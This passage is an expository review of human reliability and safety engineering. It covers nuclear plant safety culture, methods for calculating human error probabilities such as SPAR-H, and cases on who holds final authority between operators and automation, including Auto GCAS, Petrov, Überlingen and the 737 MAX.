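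Sagan doubted several remedies that high-reliability researchers favoured. Backup equipment adds complexity, and it may fail together with the main equipment or encourage people to take greater risks. Organisations learn less from close calls than they should because the people who write the reports may face blame for what happened. Secrecy keeps lessons from spreading. Strong discipline can produce prompt, consistent action, but also loyalty that leads people to cover up mistakes. Leaders who sincerely want safety also want production, promotion or military readiness.

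He also criticised how researchers had chosen their examples. If 100 organisations each have a 5 per cent chance of a serious accident every year, about 60 will have had none after ten years. A researcher who visits only those 60 will find plenty of training, careful communication and committed leaders, and may credit these for the good record, even though the other 40 may have just as much of them. Researchers who choose organisations after seeing how they performed cannot distinguish good practice from good luck unless they also study comparable organisations that failed.

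The Berkeley researchers replied that they had set out to describe how such organisations work, not to prove that their practices guarantee safety. That is a fair defence of their observations, but it does not justify managers who adopt the practices as proven. Sagan's evidence is also ambiguous, because the officer on the runway may show either luck or a last defence that worked. Perrow's claim is hard to test because he set no deadline for the inevitable accident, so a disaster seems to confirm it but a safe decade cannot refute it. Researchers could test a weaker version by rating many systems for complexity and coupling in advance, then comparing their accident rates, adjusted for how much each system operates.

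### Safety culture and plant performance

In *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance*, Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014) surveyed workers at 63 American nuclear power sites. These were 97 per cent of the sites in operation, which avoids much of the selection problem. Safety culture usually means an organisation's shared beliefs, values and attitudes about safety. The term became common after international experts used it in their assessment of the 1986 Chernobyl accident.

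In the summer of 2010, the researchers invited 6,333 randomly chosen workers to take part, and 2,876 gave usable answers, an average of 46 per site. The final analysis used 60 statements on topics such as whether safety took priority over production, which workers rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The average rating was 5.61. Workers at the same site agreed enough to justify giving each site a score, which the researchers compared with 11 measures of performance in 2010 and again in 2011.

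| Measure (higher is worse) | Correlation in 2010 | Correlation in 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned emergency reactor shutdowns | −0.37* | −0.27* |
| Safety allegations made to the regulator | −0.21 | −0.36* |
| Events caused by human error | −0.36* | −0.22 |
| Chemical impurities in plant systems | −0.27* | −0.45* |
| Production lost to unplanned events | −0.11 | −0.31* |
| Workplace accidents | 0.01 | −0.25 |

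(An asterisk marks a statistically significant correlation.)

Sites with better safety culture scores tended to perform better. Six of the 11 correlations were significant in 2010 and seven in 2011, whereas chance alone would usually produce about one among all 22. They were moderate. A correlation of −0.37 means that differences in culture scores account for about 14 per cent of the variation in shutdowns, and with only 63 sites the true correlation could plausibly lie between −0.13 and −0.57. Earlier reviews, mostly of other industries, found correlations of −0.22 to −0.39 between safety culture and accidents or injuries.

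Individual aspects of culture were less consistent predictors. Sites whose workers rated their training highly had fewer emergency shutdowns in 2010 (−0.46), but this correlation almost disappeared in 2011 (−0.09). The correlation was more stable for a questioning attitude, meaning that staff promptly identify and report problems. Where workers saw less of it, the regulator received more allegations in both years (−0.41 and −0.48), perhaps because people had lost confidence that their managers would act. Statements about personal responsibility predicted little, since nearly everyone agreed that raising concerns was their job.

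Workplace accidents did not correlate significantly with overall safety culture in either year. The number of injured workers may therefore be a poor guide to a plant's nuclear safety, since preventing injuries and keeping a reactor cool depend on rather different decisions.

Morrow and colleagues warn that one survey cannot establish cause. Good culture may prevent shutdowns, but repeated shutdowns may also lower workers' opinion of their site's culture. Old equipment or a shortage of money could harm both culture and performance. Comparing the survey with the following year's performance helps only partly, because a plant in trouble one year is often still in trouble the next, and the main correlations did not adjust for earlier performance. Some performance measures were also not fully independent of culture. Inspectors decided whether a fault reflected wider problems, such as poor decision-making,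 and might have judged a plant with a bad reputation more harshly. The results for impurities and lost production are less open to this objection.

These measures don't include reactor accidents, which are too rare to study in this way. An emergency shutdown can even be a sign that protective equipment worked. To find out whether improving culture makes plants safer, researchers would need to survey the same sites repeatedly and introduce a specific change, such as protected time for safety staff, at some sites before others. If shutdowns and human errors fell first at the sites that changed first, that would be much stronger evidence of a causal effect.

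## How human error probabilities are calculated

Reactor accidents are too rare for anyone to measure how often operators fail during them, so engineers estimate a human error probability (HEP), the chance that a person or crew fails at a defined task under stated conditions. Engineers need HEPs for probabilistic risk assessment, in which they list the sequences of failures that could damage a reactor core and estimate how often each would occur. Many of these sequences include a task that operators must perform.

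### From an accident sequence to a number

Suppose a pressurised water reactor loses all the feedwater to its steam generators. The crew can still cool the core by pumping water into the reactor and letting it out through relief valves, a method called feed and bleed. An analyst begins by defining a human failure event, such as "the crew does not start feed and bleed before the core is damaged". The definition must include the time limit and the state of the plant, because an action that is easy when every instrument works may be very hard without them.

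Next the analyst divides the task into parts, such as noticing the loss of feedwater, choosing feed and bleed, and operating the valves. The analyst assigns each part a base probability of failure and adjusts it for performance shaping factors, which are conditions such as stress, time or display quality that raise or lower a human error probability. The result goes into the accident sequence alongside the failure rates of pumps and valves.

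In an invented example, a plant loses all feedwater once in 10,000 years, the equipment for feed and bleed fails 1 per cent of the time, and the crew's HEP is 2 per cent. This sequence damages the core about three times in a million years, and the crew accounts for most of that. If the true HEP is 20 per cent, the figure rises to about 21 in a million, so a tenfold error in the HEP causes a sevenfold error in the estimated risk from this sequence.

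### THERP

Swain and Guttmann's Technique for Human Error-Rate Prediction (THERP), the source of the dependence equations described earlier, divides a task into small steps. The analyst draws a tree in which each step branches into success or failure, and looks up the probability of each failure in a set of tables. For example, an operator following a long written checklist has a 0.003 chance of omitting an item. The chance of choosing the wrong control from a group of similar ones that differ only in their labels is also 0.003. An operator who has to perform both steps therefore fails about 0.6 per cent of the time. If the operator is skilled but under a heavy workload, THERP doubles the probability for each of these routine steps, giving about 1.2 per cent. The analyst then lowers the estimate for any check by a colleague, but by less if the colleague's errors depend on the operator's.

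Diagnosis doesn't divide so easily into steps, so THERP estimates it from the time available. Its standard curve gives a control-room crew these chances of failing to diagnose a single abnormal event:

| Time since the event | Probability of no correct diagnosis |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 1 |
| 10 minutes | 0.1 |
| 20 minutes | 0.01 |
| 30 minutes | 0.001 |
| 60 minutes | 0.0001 |

The curve fits a crew that is working steadily towards the right explanation. It fits the crew at Three Mile Island poorly, because they settled on a wrong explanation early and kept to it. One accident can't refute a probability, but extra time helps much less when nobody is looking for a different explanation.

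*A framework to collect human reliability analysis data for nuclear power plants* (Park, Boring and colleagues, 2022) points out that THERP's data date from the early 1960s to the early 1980s, come mostly from outside the nuclear industry and include many expert judgements. Several later methods, including SPAR-H, rely on the same data, so two of these methods may agree only because they use the same expert judgement.

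### SPAR-H

SPAR-H (Standardized Plant Analysis Risk–Human Reliability Analysis) gave the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) a quicker method. It divides tasks only into diagnosis, with a base HEP of 0.01, and action, with a base HEP of 0.001. The analyst rates eight performance shaping factors and multiplies the base by the number for each. When a task includes both diagnosis and action, the analyst adds the two results. The multipliers for diagnosis, as the 2005 manual gives them for a plant at power, range as follows:

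| Factor | Worst conditions | Best conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Available time | ×10 (barely adequate) | ×0.01 |
| Stress | ×5 (extreme) | ×1 |
| Complexity | ×5 (high) | ×0.1 |
| Experience and training | ×10 (low) | ×0.5 |
| Procedures | ×50 (none available) | ×0.5 |
| Displays and controls | ×50 (missing or misleading) | ×0.5 |
| Fitness for duty | ×5 (degraded) | ×1 |
| Work processes | ×2 (poor) | ×0.8 |

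If there isn't enough time, or the operator is unfit to work, SPAR-H sets the HEP to 1.

Suppose a crew has to diagnose a highly complex fault under extreme stress with a misleading display. The multipliers are 5, 5 and 50, which together make 1,250. (Stress that is only "high" would have a multiplier of 2.) Plain multiplication gives

0.01 × 5 × 5 × 50 = 12.5

which is impossible, because no probability can be greater than 1. When three or more factors are worse than normal, the manual therefore requires a correction:

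HEP = (B × M) / [B × (M − 1) + 1]

where B is the base HEP and M is the product of the multipliers. Here that gives

12.5 / (0.01 × 1,249 + 1) = 12.5 / 13.49 ≈ 0.93

The formula multiplies the odds of failure instead of the probability, so the resulting probability never exceeds 1, however large the multiplier. For example, a base HEP of 0.01 means odds of 1 to 99. Multiplying those odds by 1,250 gives about 12.6 to 1, which is a probability of 0.93.

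SPAR-H applies the correction only when there are at least three bad factors, so adding a third can lower the HEP. For a poorly trained crew (×10) with a poor display (×10), plain multiplication gives 0.01 × 100 = 1, or certain failure. If the crew is also under high stress (×2), the correction applies and the HEP falls to 0.67. An analyst could avoid this by using the correction formula every time, which would give 0.50 for the first case and 0.67 for the second, but the multipliers would be no more accurate.

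### IDHEAS-ECA

In 2006 the NRC's commissioners asked for either a single method or guidance on when to use each one. One result was the NRC's *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)* (2022). By then analysts also needed human error probabilities for situations the older methods were not designed for, such as earthquakes, floods, shutdowns and the use of portable emergency pumps.

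An analyst using IDHEAS-ECA considers how a crew could fail at five functions: detecting a problem, understanding it, deciding what to do, carrying out the action and coordinating with other teams. A crew might understand the problem but decide too late to use feed and bleed, because it releases radioactive water into the containment building. The analyst can record this as a failure of decision-making, whereas in SPAR-H it would count under diagnosis.

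IDHEAS-ECA has 20 performance shaping factors. Three of them (scenario familiarity, information quality and task complexity) set the base probability. The other 17 have weights, and the method normally adds their effects instead of multiplying them. The rule for combining factors can change the result substantially. With SPAR-H's base probability of 0.01 and multipliers of 5, 5 and 50, plain multiplication gives 12.5, SPAR-H's correction gives 0.93, and adding the effects gives 0.01 × (1 + 4 + 4 + 49) = 0.58. IDHEAS-ECA uses different weights, so 0.58 isn't its estimate for that case.

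IDHEAS-ECA also separates running out of time from making a mistake:

P = 1 − (1 − Pt)(1 − Pc)

Pt is the probability that the required time exceeds the available time, even if the crew does everything correctly. Pc is the probability that the crew fails at any of the functions, even with enough time. In the earlier takeover example, the operator ran out of time in 8 per cent of failures. If the operator also had a 5 per cent chance of a cognitive failure, the total would be 1 − 0.92 × 0.95, or 12.6 per cent.

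The formula treats the two kinds of failure as independent. In practice the slow crews may often be the confused ones, which would lower the total, though never below 8 per cent in this example. Errors in the inputs are a more serious risk. Correcting a mistake takes time, so an analyst who estimates Pt from crews that made no mistakes will set it too low.

### Comparing predictions with crews

The main test of these methods was the International Human Reliability Analysis (HRA) Empirical Study, which used a research simulator at Halden in Norway. Fourteen crews of licensed operators responded to a steam generator tube rupture, and some also responded to a loss of feedwater. Each scenario had an easier and a harder version. Thirteen teams of analysts, most using different methods, received information about the plant, the crews and the scenarios and predicted the results without seeing them.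 Assessors then compared the predicted HEPs and the analysts' reasons with what the crews had done.

The harder tube rupture illustrates the difficulty the analysts faced. A ruptured tube normally sets off radiation alarms on the steam side, so the crew can tell which steam generator is leaking. In the harder version, a broken steam line removed those indications. Seven of the 14 crews failed to identify and isolate the leaking generator within the time limit, compared with one of 14 in the easier version.

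Most methods ranked the tasks in roughly the right order of difficulty. Their probability estimates were less accurate, and several underestimated the chance of error on the hardest tasks. For some tasks, the highest and lowest estimates differed by a factor of a hundred or more. Analysts often identified some of the factors that troubled the crews, but were less successful at describing how a crew would go wrong, particularly when the procedure left the operators with a judgement to make.

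To separate the effects of a method from those of the people applying it, the later US HRA Empirical Study had at least two teams use each of four methods, including SPAR-H. It used four crews at an American plant's training simulator, and the analysts could visit the plant and interview its trainers. Teams using the same method still reached noticeably different HEPs, in some cases by a factor of ten or more, because they disagreed about what the scenario demanded of the crew and how bad the conditions were.

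In SPAR-H, one analyst may rate a display "poor" (×10) and another may rate it "misleading" (×50), so their estimates differ fivefold even if they agree on everything else. Park and colleagues (2022) attribute some of the variation between analysts to a lack of guidance on choosing a level. They suggest measuring specific features, such as text size or colour coding, so that analysts rely less on judgement.

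Neither study could test a low HEP. If none of 14 crews fails at a task, the true failure rate could still be as high as 19 per cent, so the result is compatible with estimates of both 0.1 and 0.0001. With four crews, it could be as high as 53 per cent. The studies provide good evidence about how tasks rank in difficulty and about tasks that a large share of crews fail. They provide almost no evidence on whether a task with an HEP of 0.001 should have one of 0.01, and risk assessments depend on that distinction.

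### Data from training simulators

Researchers need thousands of observations to measure low error rates, and plants already produce them when they train crews. The NRC developed SACADA (Scenario Authoring, Characterization, and Debriefing Application) to collect these observations. Instructors use the software to describe what makes each part of a training scenario difficult, and after the session the crew and instructors record what went wrong and why. Plants have a reason to maintain these records because they also use them to improve training.

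The Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute's programme, HuREX (Human Reliability Data Extraction), takes its data from recordings and plant logs. Its analysts divide the crew's work into 22 types of task and count errors against opportunities. Park, Boring and Ulrich (2024), in *Simulator Data Analysis to Inform Digitalized Environment Impacts on Human Reliability*, report results from 165 training sessions in fully digital control rooms between 2017 and 2019. They include:

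| Task | Opportunities | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing readings | 6,930 | 1 | 0.01% |
| Checking the state of an indicator | 9,572 | 19 | 0.2% |
| Operating a simple control, such as a valve | 2,762 | 37 | 1.3% |
| Controlling a changing process, such as cooling the reactor | 556 | 29 | 5.2% |
| Diagnosing | 12 | 0 | – |

Crews rarely misread things, and made most of these errors when they acted. The 1.3 per cent error rate for simple controls is 13 times SPAR-H's base human error probability for an action. The two figures don't directly contradict each other, because the sessions simulated faults and emergencies, for which SPAR-H would raise the base probability, and some of the errors would have done no harm.

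The table's last row, on diagnosis, is the most important for a fast-spreading fault. HuREX recorded tens of thousands of opportunities for error, but only 12 were diagnoses. All 12 were correct, but with so few, the true error rate could still be as high as 22 per cent, so the data can't confirm or refute SPAR-H's base HEP of 1 per cent for diagnosis. A crew checks dozens of indicators in a session but usually diagnoses one main fault, so diagnoses will remain a small share of the data however long the programme runs. Researchers can collect enough of them only by pooling data from many plants.

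Idaho National Laboratory's Simplified Human Error Experimental Program (SHEEP) tries to collect more data cheaply by using students and simplified simulators. It has tested 36 licensed operators and 36 nuclear engineering students, each working alone. On the simpler simulator, students made errors on 0.94 per cent of opportunities and operators on 0.65 per cent. On the more complex one, the rates were 0.95 per cent for students and 0.30 per cent for operators.

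Substituting students and simple simulators for crews in a realistic control room can badly distort an HEP. When controlling a changing process on the simpler simulator, students made errors on 50 per cent of their opportunities and licensed operators on 35 per cent, compared with 5.2 per cent in HuREX. These figures support the laboratory's description of SHEEP as a supplement to full simulators. SHEEP is probably more useful for comparing two versions of a display than for estimating HEPs, because the same people can test both versions on the same equipment.

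### Digital control rooms

In an older control room, operators walk along panels of fixed gauges and switches. In a digital one, each operator sits at a workstation and opens the displays and controls they need, usually with a large shared screen at the front. The Korean programme studied both kinds of room and counted how many errors the crew corrected, whether the person who made the error noticed it or a colleague did:

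| Type of error | Corrected in older rooms | Corrected in digital rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | 6 of 17 (35%) | 15 of 27 (56%) |
| Interpreting the situation | 2 of 8 (25%) | 0 of 1 |
| Planning and giving instructions | 23 of 83 (28%) | 40 of 146 (27%) |
| Carrying out actions | 9 of 20 (45%) | 10 of 77 (13%) |

Park and colleagues (2024) suggest that the shared screen and personal displays help crews correct mistaken readings, while the extra work of finding and arranging windows makes it harder to correct mistaken actions. There were so few errors that the improvement in correcting readings could easily be due to chance. The decline in correcting actions is probably too large to be due to chance, but the two kinds of control room belonged to different reactor designs, so the screens may not be the cause.

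Colleagues may also find it easier to see a person reach for a switch on a wall panel than to see which control that person has opened on a private screen. In *Extracting Human Reliability Findings from Human Factors Studies*, Medema, Mohon and Boring (2021) re-examined 12 Idaho National Laboratory studies of control-room modernisation and found that operators wanted physical controls in a fixed place for urgent actions, partly so that colleagues could check them. Operators also worried that zooming in on one part of a display could push critical information off the screen. They found large overview screens helpful, and their eye movements suggested that they monitored the whole process more actively when they had one. These findings come mainly from operators' comments and researchers' observations and don't include error rates.

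In the SHEEP data, students were about four times as likely to make an error on automated tasks as on manual ones, though this result met only a lenient standard of statistical significance. Licensed operators showed no significant effect of automation. Participants were supposed to keep watching the core temperature while automatic equipment raised the reactor's power, but many students stopped doing so, which looks much like the complacency described earlier.

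The same data cast doubt on a common way of giving credit for checking. One method, the cause-based decision tree, can cut an HEP to a tenth when operators review their own work, which in effect assumes that they catch nine errors in ten. Licensed operators working alone in SHEEP corrected 12 of 52 errors on the simpler simulator and 3 of 27 on the more complex one. Students corrected none of their 82 errors on the complex simulator. Full crews in the Korean digital rooms, who could also check one another, corrected 65 of 251, about a quarter. Some of the remaining errors may have been harmless, or the crews may have corrected them after the session ended, but an analyst who applied the tenfold reduction to errors like these would get an HEP far too low.

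### Simulated operators

A computer model of an operator could repeat a rare scenario thousands of times. In *A Cognitive-Mechanistic Human Reliability Analysis Framework*, Xiao and colleagues (2025) built one with ACT-R, a long-established model of how people remember, reason, perceive and move. They ran it through scenarios from a simulator of a high-temperature gas-cooled reactor. They then trained a second program on its behaviour, used that program to generate more data, and fed the results into IDHEAS-ECA. This could be useful for new reactor designs, which have no experienced crews to observe.

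The approach can estimate how long a procedure should take, but no one has yet shown that it can predict how often crews fail. Xiao and colleagues compared their results with those from SPAR-H, whose numbers come largely from THERP, so agreement would not show that either is right. Generating more data from a simulated operator gives a more precise estimate of what the model would do, but adds no information about people. For example, if the model never persists with a false diagnosis, that failure will not appear in the data however many times the simulation is run.

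A fair test would finalize the model's predictions before real crews ran the same scenarios, then compare them with the crews' times and kinds of error. HuREX already has enough data to check a model's performance on routine steps, but not on diagnosis, where a simulated operator would be most valuable.

### Can stress and teamwork be multipliers?

Critics object that stress and teamwork change how people work, and that a multiplier on the error rate cannot represent this. The experiments described earlier give them some support. Stress generally impairs complex thinking more than simple actions, but SPAR-H multiplies the HEP by 5 for extreme stress in both diagnosis and action. For a skilled operator under extreme stress, THERP also multiplies the HEP for routine steps by 5, but it sets the HEP for diagnosis at 0.25, whatever it was before.

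Teamwork is harder to account for. SPAR-H includes it under work processes, where the worst rating for diagnosis gives an HEP only 2.5 times that of the best. Yet in the earlier dependence example, a second person cut missed faults tenfold when the two judged independently, but not at all when one followed the other. SPAR-H adjusts for dependence only between successive tasks, so it would not capture a crew like the Merlin's, in which everyone adopted one person's diagnosis.

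SHEEP allows a rough test of the objection. If a fixed multiplier could represent inexperience, the ratio of student errors to operator errors should be about the same on any equipment. Students made 1.5 times as many errors as operators on the simpler simulator and 3.2 times as many on the more complex one. This suggests that the effect of inexperience depends on complexity, although some of the difference could be chance, especially as a few people may have made many of the errors. The factors also tend to occur together. A crew without a procedure will probably find the task more complex and more stressful, so an analyst who applies all three multipliers may count one difficulty three times. *Impact of Correlation between Performance Shaping Factors on Their Multipliers* (Takao, Takeda and Kitada, 2022) examines this problem in SPAR-H.

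Defenders of the methods reply that a designer often needs only to know which change would help most. In the worked example above, the HEP was 0.93. With the correction formula applied throughout, replacing the misleading display would lower it to 0.20, while bringing the crew's stress down to normal would lower it only to 0.72. Replacing the display would still help more even if the display's multiplier were really 6 instead of 50. The ranking of changes can therefore be correct even when errors in the multipliers make the HEP itself useless.

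The evidence for rankings is also better than the evidence for absolute values. Most methods in the international study got the rough order of difficulty right. Park, Jang and colleagues (2022) report in *A Framework to Integrate Human Reliability Data Obtained from Different Sources* that errors in the Korean data became more common as procedures became more complex, in both older and digital control rooms. The complexity score accounted for the number of actions, amount of information, logic of the steps, knowledge required and difficulty of making a decision.

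This is a good defence of using HEPs to choose between displays or procedures, but the NRC also uses them to review proposed changes to a plant's licence and to judge how serious an inspection finding is. Those decisions depend on the size of the risk, as do some choices that look like rankings. In the feed-and-bleed example, the crew failed 2 per cent of the time and the equipment 1 per cent, which suggests spending on training before better pumps. If the crew's true HEP is below 1 per cent, the pumps are the larger problem, so an analyst would have to estimate the HEP to within a factor of two to know which to improve.

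## Who should have the final say, the person or the machine

Engineers have to decide whether the crew or an automatic system will act when a fault appears, even if they cannot estimate the crew's error probability precisely. The machine can advise and leave the action to the person, act once the person consents, act after a short delay unless the person vetoes it, or act without waiting. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank set out a ten-level scale in 1978, but these four options cover most practical choices.

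| The machine | What the person needs | Failure that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Advises | Time to judge the advice and do the whole task; full manual skill | The person acts late or wrongly, or follows bad advice |
| Acts with consent | Time to judge the proposal; information from another source | Nothing happens if nobody answers; approval becomes a habit |
| Acts unless vetoed | Attention at the right moment; a judgement within the veto period; a control that really stops the action | A wrong action goes ahead while the person hesitates |
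| Acts without waiting | No speed beforehand, but the skill to recover from a wrong action | A wrong action starts before anyone can stop it |

The time a person needs to respond depends mostly on how much they have to work out. *Human Factors Information and Processes* (Cardosi, Yahoodik and Lennertz, 2024), a review for the FAA, describes simulator studies from the early 1980s in which pilots took two to three seconds to notice an urgent alert, five to six to decide what to do and one or two to begin, for a total of eight to eleven seconds. *Meaningful human control in digitalization, automation/AI, and remote oversight* (Johnsen and Park, 2025) notes that when the situation is unclear, it can take ten minutes to understand a crisis and act correctly. A ten-second veto period may therefore be enough to stop an obviously wrong action, but it gives little protection against a wrong action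 that looks plausible.

As with Patriot's semi-automatic and automatic modes, consent and veto differ mainly in what happens when the person does not answer in time. Let q be the probability that the machine's proposal is wrong, W the harm from a wrong action, and M the harm from failing to take a right one. Silence costs (1 − q)M on average under consent and qW under a veto, so the veto is safer when

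qW < (1 − q)M

If 1 per cent of proposals are wrong, the veto is safer unless a wrong action does more than 99 times as much harm as missing a correct one. How often the operator fails to answer affects how much the choice matters, but not which choice is better. However, operators probably hesitate most over unusual cases, in which the machine is also more likely to be wrong. If 30 per cent of the unanswered proposals are wrong, the threshold falls from 99 to 2.3.

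A veto can also do harm when operators use it. Suppose 1 per cent of the machine's proposed actions are wrong, and operators block 80 per cent of the wrong actions but also 5 per cent of the right ones. They then block about six right actions for each wrong one. Ignoring any harm from delay, the veto is worth having only if a wrong action does more than about six times as much harm as blocking a right one.

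### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

Fighter pilots sometimes fly undamaged aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented, absorbed in a target or unconscious from the forces of a tight turn. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* attributes 75 per cent of deaths in the F-16 to such crashes. The US Air Force began fitting its F-16s with an automatic system, Auto GCAS, in September 2014.

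The software repeatedly predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. It also calculates whether an automatic recovery, in which the aircraft rolls upright and pulls up at about five times the force of gravity, would still clear the ground. It starts the recovery when waiting any longer would leave too little room. The height needed is roughly

h = v t sin γ + [v² / (g(n − 1))] (1 − cos γ)

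where v is speed, γ is the angle of the dive, t is the time before the pull begins, g is the acceleration due to gravity and n is the strength of the pull in multiples of gravity. Take a 30-degree dive at 250 metres per second. If the aircraft needs one second to roll upright before a five-g pull, it needs about 340 metres. A pilot who takes eight seconds to respond to an alarm before doing the same needs about 1,340 metres. An alarm set that high would sound during many deliberate dives, and pilots would learn to ignore it. Automatic recovery can wait until almost no pilot would still be diving on purpose.

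The system needs no action from the pilot, but the pilot can override it, according to Defence Blog. A conscious pilot therefore has the final say, and the system can still recover the aircraft if the pilot is unconscious. It can fail if its map omits a new mast, or if a disoriented pilot overrides a correct recovery because it feels wrong.

The published record is good. The laboratory credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, while *Auto GCAS*, from the manufacturer Lockheed Martin, reports 12 saves and 13 pilots. Neither page is dated, and the two organisations probably last updated their counts at different times. The EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* reports that three F-22s have been saved as well as 12 F-16s.

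Counting a recovery as a save means judging that the aircraft would otherwise have crashed. That is easy to accept for the two pilots who, as Popular Science reports, lost consciousness over Nevada about six months apart, but less certain for a disoriented pilot who might have recovered a second later. The counts also leave out crashes the system failed to prevent and recoveries it made unnecessarily, so they do not test the laboratory's claim that the system can prevent 98 per cent of these accidents. Comparing crash rates per flying hour in equipped and unequipped aircraft would be a better test.

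### Petrov's judgement

Missile warnings are harder to verify than warnings about terrain, which is easy to map and rarely changes. Acting on a false missile warning could also start a war. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, was on duty at the command centre for a new satellite warning system south of Moscow. The system indicated that the United States had launched one missile, then four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm, and no missiles arrived. The usual explanation is that the system misidentified sunlight reflected from high clouds as missile exhaust.

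Petrov later said he judged the alarm false because he expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles, he knew that the system had entered service with faults, and ground radar did not confirm the launches. The small number of missiles could reasonably be treated as strong evidence of a false alarm. Suppose an officer starts with even odds that an alarm is real. If one in 50 real attacks would begin with so few missiles, but half of false alarms would show so few, the probability of an attack falls to about 4 per cent.

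Almost everything known about Petrov's reasoning that night comes from his own testimony, most of it in interviews given more than 15 years later. He sometimes emphasised a gut feeling and sometimes the evidence, and he told the BBC in 2013 that he had thought the chances that the alarm was real were about even. General Yury Votintsev, former commander of the Soviet missile-defence forces, independently described the false alarm after he retired, but he could not confirm what Petrov had been thinking. Even a sincere account of a decision can be wrong, as when pilots in Mosier's simulator "remembered" cues that had never appeared.

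Petrov had no authority to launch missiles. His job was to pass on a judgement to commanders who had other sources of information, and nobody knows what they would have done if he had reported an attack, so the evidence does not establish the popular claim that he alone prevented a nuclear war. The case still supports treating such warnings as advice. Waiting a few minutes for radar was much less dangerous than retaliating against an attack that had not happened, and Petrov could check the warning against knowledge that was not in the satellite data.

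### Überlingen

On 1 July 2002 a Russian Tupolev 154 airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo jet collided over Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Both aircraft carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that coordinates instructions between nearby aircraft so that one crew climbs while the other descends.

A single controller in Zurich was working two positions while a colleague rested. Maintenance had degraded his radar's conflict warnings and disabled the main telephone lines. He was also busy with a third, delayed aircraft, and he noticed the conflict between the other two late.

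| Seconds before collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS alerts both crews to nearby traffic |
| 43 | Controller tells the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 29 | Controller again tells the Tupolev to descend |
| 22 | TCAS tells the Boeing to descend faster |
| 8 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb faster |

The Boeing's crew followed TCAS and descended. The Tupolev's co-pilot pointed out that the TCAS instruction was to climb, but the crew kept following the controller's instruction and descended too. The controller did not know what instructions TCAS had given either crew. When the Boeing's pilots reported their descent, about 13 seconds before the collision, he did not register the report.

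The German investigators' 2004 report found that the airline's manual gave priority to the controller's instructions and described TCAS as an additional aid, while other guidance told pilots never to manoeuvre against TCAS. The Tupolev's crew therefore had half a minute to resolve a contradiction that regulators had left in the rules. There had been a warning in January 2001, when two Japan Airlines jets nearly collided after one crew followed a controller's instruction to descend while TCAS was telling them to climb.

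In November 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN body that sets aviation standards, clarified that pilots must follow a TCAS instruction even when it contradicts a controller's, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Once a crew reports such an instruction, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the crew says the conflict is over.

Giving TCAS priority makes sense because it has more recent information than the controller. It also coordinates both aircraft, so one crew that disobeys can make both manoeuvres fail. TCAS still only advises in most airliners, where a pilot flies the manoeuvre, but the priority rule removes the decision that takes up most of an ordinary response. The FAA expects pilots to begin within five seconds. In early simulator studies that Cardosi and colleagues review, pilots took between one and seven seconds, and they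 averaged under two with a later version that alerted them to the traffic 40 seconds beforehand. They took longer when TCAS reversed an earlier instruction. The rule does not cover crews who fail to respond, so a later version of TCAS improved these reversals for cases where the other aircraft moves the wrong way.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

On the Boeing 737 MAX, pilots formally had the final say over an automatic system called MCAS. The aircraft's larger engines tended to push the nose up when the wing met the air at a steep angle. If a sensor measured too steep an angle while a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down. Pilots could stop or reverse this with a switch on the control wheel, but MCAS acted again five seconds later if the measured angle was still too steep. To keep it from acting again, they had to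 use two cutout switches.

The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) examines what Boeing expected of pilots when MCAS acted wrongly. Boeing assumed they would readily recognise the problem and counter it with the normal controls, without exceptional skill or strength. It also assumed they would follow memorised procedures and act immediately to relieve the force on the control column. FAA guidance allowed these assumptions, and Boeing used them for all its models.

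Boeing tested its assumptions about pilots in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would. It did not simulate the sensor fault that could cause the movement, so the pilots did not face the other alarms the fault would set off. Boeing classified the hazard as "major", two steps below "catastrophic". That classification determined how much protection the equipment needed, so an optimistic view of the pilots allowed a weaker design, in which a single faulty sensor could trigger MCAS.

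The assumption about how crews would respond greatly changed the apparent risk. Suppose a faulty sensor triggers MCAS once in a million flights. If one crew in 1,000 fails to cope, an accident happens once in a billion flights. If half of all crews fail, it happens once in two million.

Three crews encountered the fault in service. On each flight, the left sensor read far higher than the right one. The captain's control column began to shake to warn of a stall, and the displays on the two sides of the cockpit showed different speeds and altitudes.

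- On a Lion Air flight in October 2018, the crew countered several nose-down movements before the captain used the cutout switches. He turned the system back on, saw the problem return and cut it out again. They completed the flight using manual trim.
- On the same aircraft's next flight, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered nearly every movement, but not the last few fully, and the aircraft crashed with 189 people on board.
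- In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines crew used the cutout switches, but the stabiliser was already holding the nose down and they had to keep pulling on the column. About half a minute before impact, the recorder showed signs that the system was on again. MCAS acted once more, and all 157 people on board died.

The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts would affect pilots' responses. The Ethiopian crew's response shows that the right action may not be enough if it comes too late. Four months before that crash, the FAA had issued an emergency directive telling pilots to use the cutout switches and leave them off.

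Boeing had some evidence that response time was critical. The US House transportation committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to a simulated MCAS fault in 2012 and found the result catastrophic. FAA guidance assumed that pilots would respond in about four seconds. Other studies suggest that ten seconds is not unusual when pilots are confused. In one study that Cardosi and colleagues describe, an autopilot unexpectedly levelled off during a descent. Only seven of 16 pilots correctly understood why, and they took an average of 18 seconds to respond.

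### Changes to certification

The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. It asked the FAA to have Boeing and other manufacturers consider every likely alert as they reassessed any design that relied on an immediate, correct response from pilots, and to tell foreign regulators about the problem. It also asked the FAA to develop methods for testing assumptions about how pilots respond, write those methods into its rules, set standards for displays that show pilots what to do first, and require manufacturers to install them.

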